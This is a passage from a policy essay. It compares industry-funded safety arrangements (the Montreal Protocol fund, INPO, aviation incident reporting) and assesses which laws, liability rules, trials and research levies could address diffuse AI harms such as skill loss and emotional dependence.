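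According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, developing countries have stopped using CFCs, and the fund's projects have removed 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases, weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys. The ozone layer should recover by 2066, and the treaty will prevent hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). Governments had provided just over $3 billion by 2014, which is small relative to these benefits.

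The fund was only one reason the treaty succeeded. The treaty also limited production and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join. Substitutes were available or soon would be. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. Some electronics companies saved money by cleaning circuit boards with water or skipping the cleaning.

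Progress has been slower where substitutes are poor. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that in July 2026, nearly four decades after the treaty, delegates were still discussing the use of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, in civil aircraft. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were among the early replacements, also damage ozone, though less than the chemicals they replaced, so the fund now pays to phase them out too. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) accepts that developing countries are ahead of schedule on HCFCs, but criticises the fund for leaving part of its budget unspent.

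Independent measurement has protected the fund's achievements. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although production had supposedly ended. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, which the fund had paid to stop making CFCs. Emissions then fell sharply. The factories' own reports would probably not have revealed the cheating.

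### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt the whole American nuclear industry. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former utility executive (Wallace, 2011), reports that utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants and the government issued no new licence for 32 years. By the end of 1979, utilities had founded INPO to inspect plants, train staff, analyse incidents and help struggling operators.

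The operators pay for INPO and sit on its board, but each had a reason to want it to be strict, because another operator's accident could hurt them too. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors share further costs up to a limit. The engineer and blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted. The timing fits his explanation less well, because the financial link became strong only after INPO existed. In 1979 each owner could lose at most $5 million per reactor in this way, while another accident might have led the government to close every plant. Congress later raised the limit, and it is now more than $150 million per reactor.

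INPO inspectors, many of them experienced plant operators, give each plant a rating. The operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a careless operator pays more before anything goes wrong. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Chief executives also hear one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, which can embarrass those with the lowest ratings.

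At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, pressure from other operators worked much better once the government had intervened. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top two executives left.

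American plants became far more reliable. Their output rose from 58% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 92% in 2002, according to industry figures in Electricity Forum's *25 years after Three Mile Island, concerns linger*. However, the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and every plant joined INPO, so there is no similar group to compare them with. Higher output also doesn't prove that the plants were safer. A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the article thought owners were running old plants too hard. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the government had noticed in time.

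INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so operators can admit mistakes to one another, but the public can't easily check whether the inspectors are strict. INPO also doesn't lobby. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for oil companies alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil industry created a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside its main lobbying organisation, which made the centre's independence harder to believe.

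A shared fear of accidents may not be enough to keep companies cooperating as new ones enter an industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join INPO. If they stay out, established operators will have less influence over how the start-ups run their plants, but will still suffer from any accident that turns the public against nuclear power.

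### Reports that pilots can make without fear

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union proposed that the space agency, NASA, receive the reports, because it knew about aviation but had no power to punish anyone. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

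NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use reports to punish people, except those about accidents or crimes, which the system excludes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, provided the pilot has no other recorded violation in the previous five years. Reporting is voluntary, but this protection gives people a private reason to contribute information that mostly helps others.

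By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, according to NASA (2017). These figures show that people trust it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became safer over those decades for many other reasons, including better engines and collision-warning systems. The reports also can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. If reports of confusing runway signs doubled, the signs might have got worse, or more pilots might have decided to report them. The system is best at finding problems that people can then study in other ways.

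### Who should pay, and who should decide?

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | What it bought | How payers could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling donations | Mostly a few large operators | Donors and charities | Some treatment and research | By redirecting or withholding money |
| Gambling levy | Nearly all licensed operators | Public bodies | More money, no known effect on harm yet | By lobbying ministers |
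| Drug-review fees | Drug companies | The agency, after talks with companies | Faster reviews | By bargaining over goals at each renewal |
| Multilateral Fund | Richer countries | Donors and recipients equally | Phase-out of CFCs in developing countries | By limiting its budget |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Operators | Inspections and training | By softening standards in private |
| Aviation reports | Taxpayers, through the FAA | NASA | Early warnings | By cutting the budget or weakening confidentiality |

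Compulsory funding raised more money in gambling than voluntary funding and spread the cost more fairly. Voluntary funding can still last if staying out has serious consequences. INPO is voluntary in law, but a nuclear operator that left would have trouble with its insurer. In contrast, a gambling company that gave £10 met its licence condition and faced no penalty. The threat of compulsory funding also raises voluntary payments, as it probably did in gambling after 2019, but companies can reduce them again when the threat passes.

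Letting companies control the spending they pay for does less harm when they would suffer if the money were spent badly. A nuclear operator that let INPO become lax would risk being harmed by accidents at other plants. A bookmaker would lose little if a charity's research missed the causes of gambling addiction, and might lose revenue if the research found them. Drug companies are in between, because they profit from fast reviews but can lose a great deal if a dangerous drug damages their reputation.

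Independent control has drawbacks too, including the loss of expertise. INPO's inspectors know how a plant works because many have run one, and Britain's new commissioners lost some of GambleAware's experience when they replaced it. To keep expertise without giving payers control, the Multilateral Fund gives donors and recipients equal votes, and the aviation system gives the work to a knowledgeable body with no power to punish.

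### What the lasting arrangements have in common

The drug fees, the fund, INPO and the aviation system have all lasted more than 30 years. Each benefits those whose cooperation matters most. Drug companies get faster decisions, developing countries get money for new equipment, nuclear operators get insurance and some protection from one another's mistakes, and pilots get protection from penalties. Britain's levy offers the companies that pay it much less in return, so it depends more on continued political support.

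All four also work alongside a government or treaty that can punish. INPO needed the regulator's power to shut plants, and the fund needed limits on production. Pilots would have little use for immunity if the FAA never enforced its rules, and the drug agency can refuse an application. Shared funding has therefore supplemented regulation in these cases, and little suggests that it could have replaced it.

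Other industries pay for shared prevention and research from an established source, such as a fee schedule or dues, instead of a new appeal each year. When fees must be renewed regularly, governments can correct mistakes, as Congress did when it allowed drug fees to pay for monitoring drugs after approval. But each renewal also gives payers a chance to bargain, and an agency that can't operate without the money is in a weak position to refuse their demands.

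A funding scheme can last a long time without being successful. Drug fees have survived partly because the companies and the agency both depend on them, and they would still depend on them if the critics were right about safety. The fund has the strongest evidence of success because scientists could measure CFCs in the air, regardless of who paid for the projects.

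## Which of these remedies would reach diffuse harms from AI?

Most AI safety laws and proposals deal with catastrophes. They may prevent terrible accidents, but a company could obey most of them without spending any more to address loss of skill, emotional dependence or damage to the information environment. The main exceptions are consumer protection rules, parts of European law and proposals to pay for research.

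In Shavell's formula, a company's expected bill depends on *q*, the chance that victims sue, and cannot exceed *y*, the value of what the company owns. Several proposals would give victims more money to claim against, which in effect raises *y*. That helps when a company causes a disaster whose damage is ten times the value of its assets. When a harm is diffuse, the company can often afford to pay, but *q* is close to zero. A remedy for diffuse harm therefore has to make successful claims more likely or work without them.

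### American laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the harm must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

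Suppose a chatbot cost ten million people $1,000 each in lost skill. The total would be $10 billion, ten times the law's threshold for property damage, but it would not qualify because skill is not property and the loss did not come from a single incident. The law's yearly review is unlikely to change this, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

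New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A March 2026 amendment gave it the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Most other state AI laws deal instead with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue, but the state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $3 million about every 23 minutes.

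Congress is considering similar rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set a national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill would displace the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. But it would leave in place general law, rules for businesses that deploy AI and protections for minors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill. States could therefore still regulate many diffuse harms.

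*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. If they included laws on bias or companion chatbots, the bill could give companies less reason to prevent diffuse harm and more reason to prevent catastrophe.

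The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that under an accord signed in September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a lab follows up on signs of emotional dependence among its users, but only if the standards or the lab's own policies call for it.

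### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a harm even if no victim would bother to sue. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic thought the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

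US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy on unfairness accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A company that designed a chatbot to discourage users from leaving could therefore face an unfairness case even if each user lost little. But the same policy excludes speculative harm and usually excludes purely emotional harm, and the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Its investigation reportedly concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so it may never address loss of skill.

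California has gone further on dependence. Its SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can claim $1,000 per violation, or their actual loss if it is higher. As with copyright, a fixed sum means nobody has to put a price on the injury. But the plaintiff must still show that breaking a particular rule caused an injury, and a company that sends every reminder owes nothing if its users become dependent anyway.

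Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, SB24-205, dealt with another harm that victims can seldom detect alone. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program favours other groups, because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to disclose and prevent such discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that laws like Colorado's force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias. Even when a harm shows up in statistics, people can disagree about which differences are unfair.

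### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than the company paid to settle the books case.

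Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed it, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a diffuse harm, because the code covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists threats to societal well-being and democratic processes among the examples.

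This gives the AI Office grounds to ask a lab what its model does to the information environment. But the lab itself judges whether a risk is acceptable, and it could probably satisfy the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) without studying loss of skill. The code's safety chapter also applies only to companies that provide the most advanced models. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may have more influence than the model's developer over how attached users become.

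The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could in principle act against a product that slowly made people dependent. Since December 2, 2026 the Act has also banned systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, Bengio and colleagues' example of a harm that companies have too little reason to prevent. Victims no longer have to find out which model someone used before a regulator can act. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

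The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims can claim for medically recognised damage to their psychological health as well as for physical injury. If a system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the injury once the victim has shown that this is likely. Someone whose injury was slow to appear can have up to 25 years to claim, instead of the usual ten.

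In Shavell's formula, the directive raises *q* for the most serious cases of emotional dependence. A person who developed depression after months with a companion chatbot would have a better chance of winning, but one who only became lonelier would have no claim. Neither would a programmer whose skills had faded or a voter who believed something false, and purely financial loss is also excluded. The directive mostly makes severe, identifiable injuries easier to bill, so a company might respond by watching for users in crisis and leaving milder dependence alone.

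### Larger bills after an accident

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for disasters that they narrowly avoided. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil suggests adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the company could pay only $100 billion. The expected harm that it would never pay for is $90 million. If the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $900 million to the damages for that accident. The company would then expect to pay the missing $90 million while it still had the money. (The figures are invented.)

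A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. American law would also have to change, since most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 90 times the compensation.

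Slow harms seldom have near misses, but courts could award larger damages for harms that often escape a lawsuit. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if a company pays for only one in every hundred harms it causes, it should pay a hundred times the damage when it does. In the case of the million people who each lose $50, a company with a 1% chance of paying $5 billion would have an expected bill of $50 million, equal to the total loss. This approach fails when nobody can win even one case. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who are most of the victims of a diffuse harm.

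Another legal method lets people sue without tracing the harm to a single company. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug that had harmed people whose mothers took it during pregnancy, although she could not identify who had made her mother's pills. Each maker could be required to pay in proportion to its market share. Under the same rule, the programmer who used assistants from three equally large companies could recover a third of the loss from each. But courts have rarely applied the rule to other products, because it works best when the products are interchangeable. AI assistants differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. The programmer would also have to prove that AI, rather than age or a change of job, had caused the loss.

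*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes that if a lab cannot cover the damage from a catastrophe, the other labs should pay the rest. If the responsible lab had $100 billion and the others could raise $300 billion, the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would recover 40% of their losses instead of 10%. Riskier labs would owe more, and all labs would have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools, as nuclear operators do.

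The obvious objection is that a lab might take more risks if its rivals shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is to require the responsible lab to use up its own money before its rivals contribute. For diffuse harms, the more serious problem, which Friedman acknowledges, is that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find labs liable, because there are then few damages to share.

Compulsory insurance has the same limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to control risk outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring major labs to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. The strongest doubt is whether anyone can price such rare events. An insurer that underestimated the risk would collect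 premiums without demanding enough care.

Trout sees much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and accidents involving a company's own customers, because customers already punish unsafe products. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it does not apply to a loss of skill that customers fail to notice. Insurance would not help with that loss either, because the insurer would never receive a claim.

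### Trials before release

Making a company pay for the damage its product does may not work when the company and the government disagree about how dangerous the product is. Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user. The government expects each user's access to do $150 of damage to other people, but the company expects only $20. If the government charges for the damage after it happens, the company expects to pay $20 per user and releases the product.

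Charging in advance on the regulator's estimate would stop a full release, but it makes a trial hard to arrange. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, and a developer that expected to pay less by sounding worried would have reason to misstate its beliefs. They recommend that the regulator limit the number of people in the trial and then decide from the results whether to allow a full release. The best number is

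*μ* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*, the number of testers needed to be sure of learning how harmful the product is. *N* is the whole population, and *α* measures how quickly the chance of learning rises as more people take part. *Λ* compares the expected gain per person from a well-informed decision later with the expected loss per tester now.

Take a population of 100 million, *κ* = 1 million, *α* = ½ and *Λ* = 0.01. The best trial has 250,000 people and a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that was optimistic enough to double *Λ* would want a trial with a million people. A limit of 250,000 works without anyone having to discover what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large. (The inputs are invented.)

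The case for trials is stronger when people overlook harm to themselves, because the developer then has less reason to hold the product back. Guerreiro and colleagues also argue that the case for rules before release, rather than bills afterwards, is stronger when a harm is hard to measure or trace to a developer. A trial can help with both problems, because the regulator knows which product the testers used and can compare them with other people.

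But if detecting the harm with certainty took ten million testers instead of one million, the formula would recommend a trial of only 25,000 people, with a 5% chance of finding it, because each tester would reveal less. The model also assumes that the results arrive before the regulator decides on a full release. Loss of skill might take years to appear, and by then the lab would have replaced the product. A small trial also cannot show how public debate changes when everyone uses the same chatbot. A regulator could address some of these problems by approving the product but requiring the company to follow a random sample of users afterwards, as drug regulators sometimes do.

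An overcautious regulator could do a lot of damage with this power. If society's beliefs about risk are too pessimistic and the optimistic developer is right, people would needlessly lose a useful product. The model cannot show this loss because it measures welfare using society's beliefs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar for the most advanced models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that large labs can afford to comply with such rules more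 easily than the competitors who might replace them.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a trial like the 28-day one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, but not for one that followed people's skills for a year. Evaluators inside labs might do more about diffuse harms, because they could see the companies' usage records. They would need instructions to look at how people use the products as well as what the models can do.

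### Paying for research

A government could also require labs to spend a minimum amount on safety. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can check. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. In Gan's example, a lab initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. If customers gave up about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, and the lab used more of the freed computing power early on, the chance would fall to 51%.

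Gan finds that customers lose less when the computing power is taken from capability research if they could use little of what that research would free when it ended, or if the lab already uses more than about 64% of its computing power for capability research. One lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking it from research. As in Gan's other work, the probabilities describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

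The main practical objection is that regulators may not be able to tell safety research from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions can count as either, so a lab could meet its quota by relabelling existing work. Gan's model covers only loss of control. A lab that had to raise its safety share from 6% to 10% could spend the whole increase on loss of control, and would have some reason to, because studies of dependence or skill use little computing power and would add little to the share. A minimum safety budget set in money would suit diffuse harms better, especially if the law reserved part of it for them.

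Under a levy, the labs would no longer choose which research to fund. Gan notes that Jones ended his paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on the specialised chips used for AI should pay for safety research. Another option is a levy on revenue, like Britain's on gambling. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone, more than six times the original size of the labs' joint research fund. At the 1.1% that British online gambling companies pay, it would raise almost $750 million.

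An independent body could spend this money on harms that nobody can yet trace or price, for which evidence is scarcest. It could follow several thousand students or doctors for ten years, whatever happened to the companies whose products they used. But the researchers would also need protected access to the companies' records, which money alone would not give them.

A levy has serious weaknesses. Like the gambling levy, it would give companies little reason to make their products safer. Politicians can also divert the money, as American states did with most of their tobacco settlement. Even an honest research body might spend the levy on studying catastrophes rather than diffuse harms if its scientists, like many in the field, thought catastrophes were more important.

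### Checking for harm where people use AI

Schools, hospitals and employers may be better placed than labs to notice some diffuse harms. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises AI rules that focus on models' dangerous abilities. It argues that harm usually comes from how a model, its users and an institution interact. It cites the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, when the government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences although failing public services had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that organisations using AI assess the risks of each use, with help from outside experts.

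A hospital could check for loss of skill by having its doctors carry out one colonoscopy in ten without AI and tracking how often they found growths. If the rate fell, the hospital could require more practice without having to prove which company was responsible or put a price on the skill. It would also have a reason to act, because it might be liable for missed tumours.

Small organisations would find such checks expensive, so the essay calls for shared infrastructure. The approach also leaves out people who use a chatbot at home, where much emotional dependence develops and no employer or school is responsible for them.

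### The case against rules for poorly measured harms

Some of these harms may be small or nonexistent, and some products that look harmful may help. The trials of AI tutors resulted in both large gains and large losses, so a ban on AI in schools after the worst result would have deprived the students in Sierra Leone of a lot of learning.

Regulators who act on early evidence will make many such mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they investigate 20 suspected harms, of which two are real. Their studies detect a real harm 80% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time. On average, they will find 1.6 real harms and 1.8 false ones, so more than half of their rules would address harms that don't exist. Repeating each study before making a rule would remove most of the false alarms but would cause some delay.

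A rule also has to be based on something regulators can measure, and a poor measure can make matters worse. If a regulator limited the hours people spend with a chatbot, a company could make each hour more absorbing. The limit would also treat a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all evening the same as someone who uses it to learn a language. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem for employers, and here the regulator is in the employer's position.

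Rules about public information are also dangerous because a government that can punish false statements can use that power to punish its critics. The US Constitution protects many false statements for that reason. Even people who think AI is damaging public debate may prefer to accept the damage rather than let officials decide what is true.

These arguments are strong against bans and heavy fines while the evidence is thin, but much weaker against measures that produce evidence, such as a levy, access to records or follow-up studies. Companies have little reason to measure these harms themselves, so waiting for better evidence could mean waiting indefinitely. A legislature could set a date to review what researchers had found, and tighten or drop the rules accordingly.

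### Which gaps remain?

The table assesses each remedy against the four properties that make a harm diffuse. "Yes" means the remedy can still work when a harm has the property named in that column. The entries are judgements, and those for proposals assume that a legislature adopts them roughly as their supporters intend.

The remedies that face the fewest obstacles mostly produce knowledge or depend on someone other than the developer to act. None would yet make a developer pay when people who use its products at home gradually lose skills. A government could charge developers for this harm later if researchers found something to measure in each product, as they did with lead in petrol.

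| Remedy | Slow | Widely shared | Hard to trace | No price | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and the bills in Congress | No | No | No | No | They cover only catastrophes |
| White House Accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Standards still to come |
| FTC powers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Seldom a fine for a first offence |
| California's SB 243 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Covers only companion chatbots |
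| EU code of practice | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labs judge which risks are acceptable |
| EU product liability | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Requires a recognised injury |
| Punitive damages | No | Partly | Partly | No | Someone must first win a lawsuit |
| Market-share liability | No | No | Partly | No | Victims must still prove that AI harmed them |
| Shared liability or compulsory insurance | No | No | No | No | No effect without successful claims |
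| Trials before release | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Effects that take years or need mass use |
| Amodei's plan | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Waits too short for slow harms |
| Minimum share of computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labs can spend it all on catastrophes |
| Research levy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reason for a company to change its product |
| Checks by organisations that use AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | People who use AI at home |
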